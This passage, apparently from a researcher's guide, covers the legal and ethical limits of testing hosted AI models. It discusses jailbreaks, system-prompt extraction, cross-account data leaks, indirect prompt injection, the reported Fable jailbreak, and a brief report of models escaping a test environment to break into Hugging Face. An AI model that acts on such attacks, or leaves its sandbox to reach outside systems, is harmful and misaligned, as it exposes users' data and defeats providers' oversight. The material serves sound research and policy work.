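Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2016 support that conclusion. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter forbidding further access and blocked its IP addresses, but the company switched addresses and continued to access the site. In *United States v. Nosal*, former employees of a recruitment firm used a current employee's login after the firm had cancelled theirs. The court held that Power Ventures and the former employees had acted without authorisation. A banned researcher who borrows a colleague's password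 is in much the same position as those former employees.

Someone who opens a new account has a better defence. If the provider sells accounts to anyone with a bank card, a court might decide that the service is open to the public and that the ban is only a rule about who should use it. The form of the ban may also matter, because an automated suspension that gives no reason is weaker evidence than a lawyers' letter that the provider has withdrawn all permission. But neither argument is strong enough for a study to rely on. A suspended researcher should get written permission to return, or move the work to an open-weight model.

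People without authorisation could also be charged with causing reckless or accidental damage. Albert and colleagues suggest that a provider's response costs might be enough for the accidental offence even if the user did no damage. This seems to go too far, because the statute requires the access to have caused both damage and loss. A banned user who only reads a model's answers has probably not committed that offence, however much the provider spends responding to the access.

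### A tester extracts another user's data

A researcher who gets a hosted assistant to reveal another customer's stored conversation faces more legal risk than one who gets it to write a phishing email. The provider keeps that conversation behind the other customer's login, so it closely resembles the "files, folders, or databases" that the Supreme Court gave as examples of closed areas. On the "off limits" reading, the researcher has exceeded authorised access. On the narrower reading, the researcher can still argue that the model supplied the record and that nobody entered the other account. This is a serious legal defence, but a poor reason to run the experiment.

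Good intentions are no defence, because the law requires a person to have intended the access but not any harm. A tester who plans to report the flaw still intends to obtain the record. An unexpected disclosure is different because the researcher did not seek it, but if the researcher then repeats the prompt 100 times to see how many other conversations appear, the access is clearly intentional. The Stored Communications Act, a separate federal law, also restricts unauthorised access to stored messages.

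Researchers can usually demonstrate a data leak between accounts without accessing a stranger's data. They can open two accounts with the provider's permission, put an invented secret in one and try to retrieve it from the other.

The law is less clear when the attack is indirect. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a victim's AI assistant reads and follows them. Albert and colleagues point out that the victim's assistant then does the accessing, and the victim intended nothing wrong. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker used the victim as a tool, but Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory that a court might not accept. This gap in the law protects attackers as much as researchers, so a court might well try to close it. Researchers should therefore plant such instructions only where their own test accounts will read them.

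### A tester enters the provider's servers

The law is clearest about someone who breaks into the computers behind the model. Suppose a tester finds a staff password in a model's output, uses it to log in to an internal server without permission, and obtains information from that server. Under any reading of *Van Buren*, the tester accessed the server without authorization, even if they planned to report the weakness.

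A bug bounty can authorise such a test, but only for the systems and methods it covers. The tester in this example should report the password without trying it.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* observes that if someone uses a model's output to hack another site, the hacking may violate the CFAA, but using the model does not. It is less clear how the CFAA applies when a model acting by itself leaves its test environment and breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The information offence requires intentional access, and the testers may not have intended that access. Researchers who had already seen a model do this would find it harder to claim that they did not expect it.

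### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

Since May 2022, the Justice Department's charging policy has directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research, which Longpre and colleagues quote, is stricter than the ordinary one. The person's only purpose must be to work on a security flaw, and the findings must serve mainly to make people or systems safer. The policy also directs prosecutors not to charge someone with exceeding authorised access only because they broke a public website's terms.

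This greatly reduces the risk for a careful researcher who studies data leaks or prompt injection. It is less reassuring for a misuse study because the definition refers to security flaws, and a researcher who measures how persuasive a model's propaganda is may not be testing for one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Justice Department has acknowledged a gap in the legal protection for AI research. A propaganda study is also much less likely to violate the CFAA in the first place, so the gap matters most for studies that combine a social question with an intrusive method.

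The policy does not change the statute. Albert and colleagues stress that the department could withdraw the policy at any time, and it gives researchers no right to have a court dismiss a charge. Companies can still bring civil suits, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors. California, where several of the largest providers are based, has its own computer crime law, very similar to the CFAA.

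In August 2025, EFF still counted changes in federal policy and court rulings among the recent improvements, which suggests that the policy had survived the change of administration that January. The department can revise the policy without Congress, so a team should read the current version in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, shortly before starting work.

### Whether a model's filter is a lock under copyright law

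Section 1201 of the DMCA was written for works such as encrypted films. It prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to decrypt the work, or to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires some information or process, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password on a subscription website is a clear example.

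It is unclear whether a model's safeguards fit this description, or what copyrighted work they protect. Copyright can cover the filters and interface, which are computer programs, but sending a prompt does not necessarily give access to their code. Whether copyright protects a model's parameters is unsettled, and users of a hosted model may never access those either.

A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof that the owner lost anything. If a court counted every successful jailbreak prompt as a separate act, 5,000 of them would cost a researcher at least $1 million. A provider suing for breach of contract would normally have to prove its losses from the prompts, which might be very small.

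Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The existing exemption for good-faith security research covers only devices that the researcher lawfully acquired or systems whose owner has authorised the work, so it does not help someone who tests a hosted model without the provider's consent. Some research on hosted models also concerns bias or other harmful output that may not count as a security flaw.

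### Why the Copyright Office refused an AI exemption

In the Copyright Office's 2024 rulemaking round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters including HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, wanted to extend it to "trustworthiness" research, which would include studies of discrimination, copyright infringement and synthetic sexual images. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of the research. In October, IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office had nevertheless refused the exemption.

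The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) gives the reasons. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to it. She examined three kinds of barrier.

Account logins are access controls under section 1201, but most district courts have held that entering a valid password does not circumvent them, even if the owner did not authorise the person to use that password. On this view, a banned researcher who opens a new account does not violate section 1201. The researcher might still violate the CFAA, because that law depends on whether the person had permission to use the computer, not on whether they circumvented an access control.

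The Register found that rate limits do not control access in the sense the law requires. They only limit how often users can send requests, without requiring a key or a code. A researcher whose program waits before trying again is complying with the limit.

The Register reached a similar conclusion about filters and trained refusals, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through them in normal use without any special information from the owner. Even if they did control access, a jailbreak prompt would probably not circumvent them, because the system processes it like any other prompt. The prompt defeats the safeguard's purpose but leaves its mechanism running. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training would also be a poor basis for a claim, since research has shown that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken it by accident.

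The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It argued that a researcher circumvents an access control by using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt, which the provider trained the model to keep secret. This is the most plausible example because a system prompt is an existing text that copyright might protect. It still fits the definition of an access control badly, because a password lets authorised people in, whereas there may be no wording that is supposed to make the model reveal its system prompt to a user.

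The Register also found that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem, because the provider would still control the platform. The researchers' own evidence supported this. The jailbreak study *MasterKey* limited its tests of the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot because repeated attempts led to account suspensions, and it mentioned no fear of section 1201. The artist whom Midjourney had banned opened two more accounts and completed his project, and the Register saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim for doing so. She also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research outside it was illegal.

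Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, later said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply was not within the scope of 1201", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Researchers therefore have an official opinion that they probably do not need an exemption for ordinary jailbreak prompts. A court would give that opinion some weight but could disagree with it. The opinion also does not cover more intrusive methods, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research with a purpose other than security.

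According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office announced ten classes of exemption for public comment. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full procedure. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the existing exemptions, so that exemption should continue until October 2030.

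Anyone seeking a section 1201 exemption for AI research will need better evidence than the petitioners had in 2024. The most useful evidence would be a project that a named team abandoned specifically because of section 1201, preferably documented by a lawyer's letter or a refusal from the university. If the provider would have closed the account anyway, the Register is likely to recommend against an exemption again.

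### Breach of contract and trade secrets

A provider has a much simpler case in contract law. It needs to prove only that the user agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss, not that a prompt was a form of hacking. The loss is often the weakest part of the claim. If 500 prompts cost $20 to process and the researcher paid for them, the provider has little to claim unless it can show further harm. It can also ask a court to order the researcher to stop. The $100 limit in the consumer terms applies to what the company owes, so it would not protect the researcher.

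Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider could claim this protection for its parameters, its training methods and perhaps its system prompts. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering, but not by theft, deception or breaking a duty of secrecy. Researchers who infer a model's size from ordinary answers can therefore argue that their method was lawful, although the provider will reply that its terms prohibited it. Someone who obtains a system prompt by pretending to be an employee has a weaker defence, and publishing the prompt would make the damage much harder to undo.

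Companies have started to use these claims against each other. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The complaint combined trade secret and contract claims with claims under the CFAA and section 1201. Because the allegations were against a commercial rival, they are weak evidence of how a provider would treat a university team that reported the same flaw.

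### Whether anyone has sued or charged a model researcher

OpenAI made the best-known accusation of hacking by prompt. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement, citing examples in which ChatGPT reproduced the newspaper's articles. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. Albert and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI companies may call carefully written prompts hacking when it suits them.

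The judge did not need to rule on whether prompts can be hacking, because OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the Times's lawsuit and did not bring a claim under the CFAA. In April 2025, he allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to go ahead. The Register found no clear link between OpenAI's accusation and section 1201. The episode shows how a provider may describe unwelcome testing, but it is not evidence that a court would agree.

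There is little evidence of legal action against independent model researchers. Those who asked for the copyright exemption had every reason to cite a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but by October 2024 they had given the Copyright Office no concrete example under section 1201. The Office also noted several published studies of jailbreaks tested on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any apparent legal trouble. This suggests that lawsuits over ordinary jailbreak research were rare at that time. It is weaker evidence about threats that researchers kept private, or about the two years since.

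People still worry because security researchers have long faced legal action. Albert and colleagues cite an online archive of companies' legal threats against security researchers that goes back decades, and say that federal and state prosecutors have also pursued people who acted in good faith. A threat can stop a project even without a sound legal basis. A student who receives a letter citing the CFAA may have to pay a lawyer before learning that the claim is weak, and a university may prefer to cancel the study.

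## Checking other countries' laws, illegal content and export controls

If a researcher in Manchester sends prompts to an American company's model and the requests run in a data centre in Dublin, the experiment is connected to three legal systems. The researcher may not know that Ireland is involved, because providers can move work between data centres without telling users where a request ran.

Countries also claim wide jurisdiction over computer crime. British law can apply if either the accused or the target computer was in the country at the time. The European Union requires its members to claim jurisdiction over attacks by people in their territory and attacks on systems located there. The same study can therefore be lawful under one country's law and an offence under another's.

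### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution does not have to prove damage, and the Act has no defence for research.

Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied those words to an American Express employee who had permission to view certain customers' accounts and looked at others. It held that permission to view one account did not extend to another of the same kind. A provider could similarly argue that it consents to ordinary questions but not to attempts to extract a system prompt. The researcher would answer that typing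 into the prompt box is the access the provider sold. The offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, so a clear ban in the usage policy weakens the researcher's position more than a vague one.

Running a program also counts as access under the Act, so a banned user who returns under a new name may commit the offence just by asking an innocent question, much as under the American law on unauthorised access.

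Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the impairment was intentional or reckless, and carries up to ten years in prison. In a 2006 case, a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving emails, but not to a flood of them meant to disrupt it. As under the American damage offence, studies that test whether prompts can overload the service are most at risk. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for such crimes, so a team that publishes working attack software needs separate legal advice.

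### The defence that British ministers promised

Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported that security minister Dan Jarvis promised on 3 December 2025 to add a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act. A statutory defence is a protection written into law that a defendant can use in court. In a written answer of 23 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), Jarvis said the government was still reviewing the Act.

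The next day, a House of Commons committee debated two additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Both would have required a review within 12 months of the bill becoming law, but not created a defence. Their sponsors withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In the House of Lords, Holmes proposed a defence in *Amendment 360* to a separate bill on crime and policing. The government then announced in May that it would put the reform in its National Security Bill.

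The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published on 21 May 2026, reports the details officials had shared with people outside government. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they could not confirm that it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, be British nationals and hold a particular accreditation. Only about 300 people had it, roughly 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 skilled cybersecurity workers.

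Such a defence would do almost nothing for research on hosted models. Sending prompts to a model is not scanning, and a researcher who stopped at the first sign of a leak could not show that the data came from another customer's account and was not hallucinated. Officials also had not explained how the requirement to work personally would apply to tests by AI agents. These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. As of that report, researchers in Britain had been promised a defence but did not yet have one. A team should check whether Parliament has since passed the bill and in what form.

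Officials reportedly worry that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. This is some evidence against the officials' worry, but it comes from people who want the change, and those countries could have had trouble without reporting it.

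### The European Union's minimum rules

The European Union adopted Directive 2013/40/EU in August 2013, and member states had to put its minimum rules into national law by September 2015. They must punish intentional access to an information system "without right" when the person breaks through a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. "Without right" means that neither the owner nor national law permits the access. They must also punish interference with systems and data, interception, and the supply of tools meant for these crimes.

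The directive's preamble contains the most useful passage for someone who merely breaks a usage policy. Under it, a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. The Computer Misuse Act contains no such statement. The preamble also excludes testing that the owner has commissioned. But courts use a preamble only to interpret a directive and are not bound by it as they are by the articles, and member states may punish more than the minimum. It also remains uncertain whether a model's safety filter counts as a "security measure".

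### Portugal's defence for researchers

Portugal has gone further than the directive requires. Its government published Decree-Law 125/2025 on 4 December 2025, the day after Jarvis's promise, and the decree came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). As HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains, Article 7 of the decree amends the country's cybercrime law. The new Article 8-A can exempt even unauthorised access and interception from punishment, as ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* and Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* describe some of the conditions. In full, the researcher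 must:

- act only to find flaws that the researcher did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them;
- seek no economic advantage beyond normal professional pay;
- do no more than is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting services or altering data;
- respect data protection law;
- avoid certain methods altogether, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and malicious software;
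- report the flaw promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre;
- keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair.

A researcher in Lisbon who extracts a hosted assistant's system prompt and reports it can reasonably claim this protection if the weakness counts as a vulnerability. A researcher who retrieves a stranger's conversation probably breaks the condition on personal data. The protection doesn't cover a propaganda study because, like the American charging policy, it applies only to work on security flaws. The deletion rule can complicate peer review, since reviewers may ask for the raw responses months after the provider has fixed the problem.

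A researcher who ran the same experiment in Manchester would have no equivalent protection. Portugal's exemption also has no effect abroad, so an American provider could still sue in California, and a prosecutor elsewhere could still apply another country's law to the same prompts.

### What the European code of practice promises evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

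Signatories to that chapter agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their models for monitoring after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

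The code's promise protects model research better than anything in the criminal statutes, because it covers the model itself and forbids account bans as well as lawsuits. Its weakness is that the provider publishes the criteria for evaluators and assesses the applications. A doctoral student who finds a serious flaw using an ordinary API key may not count as an evaluator under the code. The promise also does not bind prosecutors or companies that did not sign the code.

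### Content that is illegal to produce

Neither the provider's permission nor a good purpose normally makes it legal to generate sexual images of children. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, or an artificial image that looks like one. The maximum sentence is ten years. The "legitimate reason" defence covers possessing or distributing such an image, but not making one. There is a narrow exception for work necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but university researchers can't safely assume that a safety study qualifies.

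Laws against making child abuse images block direct testing of image and video models. A tester who asks a model for such an image commits the crime if the model produces it, and even a request that the model refuses might count as an attempt. The provider's own safety staff face the same problem. American federal law also covers realistic computer-generated images and has no general exemption for research. It requires providers to report apparent child abuse material they discover to a national clearing house, so a researcher could lose an account and face a police inquiry over a single experiment.

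Some indirect methods are lawful. Testers can compare digital fingerprints of a model's training images with those of known illegal images, or review the design of the filters without running the image generator. Both methods usually require the provider's cooperation, and neither shows directly what the finished model will do.

In November 2025 the British government proposed to fill this gap through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. At that point Parliament still had to approve the scheme, and ministers had to settle the safeguards and name the testers. A team cannot rely on the announcement and needs written authorisation under rules that are in force. An academic group that is neither a developer nor a child protection body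 might have to work through one of those organisations.

Some other laws allow for research. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a model's instructions for a bomb. Since 2019 the Act has expressly recognised academic research as a reasonable excuse. A misuse study in Britain can therefore be lawful even if it obtains such instructions, but the researcher should have the study plan and the university's approval on file beforehand.

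### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

Export controls can take away a researcher's access to a model even when the experiment is legal everywhere. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted.

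The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to named customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the military-intelligence regulation odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country.

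The main legal question is whether a person who only sends prompts receives an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review argues that a user who never sees the model's parameters or source code has not received the technology, and notes that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the deemed export rules exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can reverse engineer it, so the possibility of copying is by itself a weak reason to treat access as a release.

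Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority at least plausible. He suggests that particular answers, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon, might count as controlled technology. This theory supports restricting dangerous answers much better than it supports banning every question. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far. The bill had not become law by mid-June.

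#### The reported jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

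Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and outsiders would need the Amazon report to repeat the test. Still, the test addresses the right question of how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do, which Sacks's description leaves out. Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete, because it said the method was used to find flaws but did not mention the exploit code.

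#### The effect on researchers and the lifting of the order

The rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If Anthropic had been able to identify which users were foreign nationals, a doctoral student on a visa would have lost access while American colleagues kept it. Rozenshtein warned that the order could also exclude some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

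Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, arguing that the restrictions would slow down people who find and fix flaws. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. This shows the value of that kind of model, but not how much work stopped in June, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that the administration's real aim was to block everyone, including Americans, but he offered no direct evidence.

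Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Independent researchers had to wait longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. A lawsuit filed on 23 June had challenged the order's legal basis, but lifting the controls did not settle whether remote access is an export.

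When the model came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to a weaker model. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Results from before and after the shutdown are therefore not directly comparable, although the model's name stayed the same.

The episode also sets an uncomfortable precedent for researchers, because one report of a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a model from all its users, including people studying it. Anthropic said that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

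### Sharing findings and tools across borders

Export rules can also apply to a researcher's own results. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that technical information is still subject to export controls when a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the article, asked models from four American developers plain questions about military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Working with an export control expert, it judged that every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. It did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show whether the information would work.

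The article treats the provider as the exporter when a foreign user obtains a controlled answer. It also notes that an engineer who emails controlled drawings abroad is an exporter, and the same reasoning would apply to a researcher who emails a colleague a file of controlled answers. Sending the file to a South African colleague in the next office could be a deemed export, although sending it to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent.

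The United States and the European Union both control exports of certain systems for generating, delivering or commanding "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. They also control exports of some of the technology for developing it. Since international negotiators revised the control list in 2017, these technology controls have excluded information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A private report to a foreign software maker therefore carries much less legal risk than selling a complete attack platform to a foreign customer.

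American export rules on dual-use technology do not apply to published information, so publishing openly usually solves the problem. These rules also let researchers send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers if they intend to publish it. The separate rules on military information have a narrower exception. A model's answer does not count as published just because anyone could have asked the same question, so a team should ask its university's export control office to review sensitive answers before sharing them.

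A confidentiality agreement with a provider can put a team's fundamental research exemption from export controls at risk. The exemption covers work whose results the researchers are free to publish. It allows a short review to remove the provider's proprietary information, but if the provider can veto the paper, the whole project may lose the exemption. The team would then need to check whether any foreign member requires a licence to see the results.

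## Weighing the harm a study could do

Publishing a finding openly may solve a researcher's export control problem but still give criminals a working attack tool. Laws and contracts determine who may punish the researcher, but a study that complies with them can still hurt other people. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out that both running an experiment and publishing it can do harm. For example, a team with the provider's consent might get a hosted model to reproduce a stranger's home address, then print the address in a paper as proof. Even if no law forbade this, it would expose the stranger to harm that the team could have avoided by blacking out the address. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading academic security conferences, warns authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do a study, or not to publish a finished one.

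### The four principles of the Menlo Report

Security researchers usually start from the framework that Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues (2012) set out in *The Menlo Report* with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They took three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and added the fourth:

- **Respect for persons:** people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also respect people who are not subjects but whom the work affects.
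- **Beneficence:** researchers avoid harm, and assess probable harms and benefits systematically.
- **Justice:** researchers share the burdens and benefits fairly, and do not choose people to study merely because they are convenient.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers check the relevant laws and contracts, are open about their methods and results, and answer for the consequences.

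The provider of a hosted model supplies the computing power, and its staff may have to investigate alarms that a test sets off. If the provider consents, most of these concerns are resolved. For studies without consent, *The Menlo Report* expects researchers to respect contracts, but it accepts that legal rules can conflict with the public interest. Researchers who break such rules need an ethical justification and must be ready to accept the consequences. USENIX has a similar policy on terms of service. Authors who broke them must at least have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, but they may leave the details out of the paper. A breach of terms is therefore a reason against a study, but not a decisive one. The Menlo framework also counts damage to reputation as a harm. If the finding is accurate, that damage should carry little weight, because the provider's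 customers are better off knowing.

Other users of the model never agreed to the experiment and may not know about it. A heavy test could slow their service, and a successful attack could expose their conversations. *The Menlo Report* suggests that a provider can sometimes consent on its customers' behalf when asking them all is impractical. Such consent is reasonable for a small extra load on the servers, but much less so for reading someone's stored messages.

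People whose details are in the training data have even less control. Most don't know that a model has learned from their text, and a researcher cannot ask millions of strangers for permission. The researcher can still protect them by removing identifying details and destroying sensitive records after the study. Justice matters too, because these people bear the risk of exposure while the researchers get a publication and the provider gets a better product.

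The owner of a target system can consent or refuse in the usual way, but the owner of a machine that the attack reaches by accident cannot.

A study benefits the public by showing what models can do, but harms it if criminals learn more from the paper than defenders do. *The Menlo Report* lists "malicious actors" among the stakeholders for this reason. Researchers have to predict what these actors would do with the results, even though the actors' interests deserve no protection.

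### Why ethics boards often miss this work

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, protect the people researchers study. American federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A team that asks a model to attack a practice server does neither. The board may therefore decide that the study is outside its remit, even if the team plans to publish a program that anyone could use to attack a hospital. Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues propose that boards ask whether the research could harm people, instead of whether people take part in it.

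Boards may also exempt research on data that is already public. Text from a web page looks public, but the person it names may not have expected a chatbot to repeat it. Many boards lack the technical knowledge to spot such risks, and many computer scientists never consult a board because they believe they are not studying people.

Even a thorough ethics review can miss a study's main danger. If a team tests how persuasive a model's propaganda is, the ethics review board will examine how the team treats the participants who read it, but may not ask whether the team should release the prompts. USENIX tells authors that a board's approval does not replace their own analysis.

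### Attacking a model whose data was already public

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) wanted to show that language models leak their training text, but they did not want to expose anything secret. They attacked GPT-2 because OpenAI had published the model and had collected its training text from the public web, where anyone could already find whatever they extracted. They also extracted whatever memorised text they could find, and did not develop a way to target particular people.

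The team had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, ranked them by how likely they were to be memorised, and checked 1,800 by searching the web. OpenAI then compared these with the training data. In all, 604 were memorised, including 46 that named people outside news stories and 32 that contained contact details.

Public information can still cause harm when it appears out of context. One person had put a phone number and address online as contact details for a software project, and GPT-2 reproduced them in an unrelated passage. Carlini and colleagues partly masked such details in the paper and got that person's permission to use the example. They also told OpenAI about their findings.

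Carlini and colleagues admitted that masking could not fully protect anyone, because a reader could repeat the attack and recover the details. They still published the paper and released their code, because they judged that the benefits outweighed the harm and they could not privately warn everyone who was training a large model. This was a good reason, because the leaks did not depend on the paper. They found a memorised passage among 1,000 samples of GPT-3's output that OpenAI had released.

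The precedent is harder to follow on a hosted model. A team can still mask names and ask permission, but if the training data includes private messages, a successful extraction exposes them to the researchers before anyone can mask them. OpenAI also helped Carlini's team check the results, and two of the team's twelve members were affiliated with the company.

### Withholding a prompt

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) faced a harder publication choice with *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* because their program could attack real software. A "one-day" vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some system owners have not yet fixed. The team recreated 15 such flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attacks could not reach real users. Their agent, a program that lets a model take actions, could browse websites, run commands and write files.

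Using GPT-4 and the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). It exploited none with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open models.

Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their work before publishing. The company asked them not to release their agent's prompt, so they offered it only on request. But they described the agent's tools, named the standard framework it used and listed the flaws. The whole agent took 91 lines of code. A skilled attacker could probably have written a substitute prompt, so withholding the original mostly hindered people with less skill.

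Withholding the prompt also hindered science by making agents harder to compare. Fang and colleagues complained that another group's agent seemed to perform much worse than theirs, and that they could not easily tell why because the group had not released its details. They suspected that the prompt was the reason. Anyone comparing a new agent with Fang and colleagues' had the same difficulty unless the team agreed to share its prompt, and the paper does not explain who would qualify to receive it.

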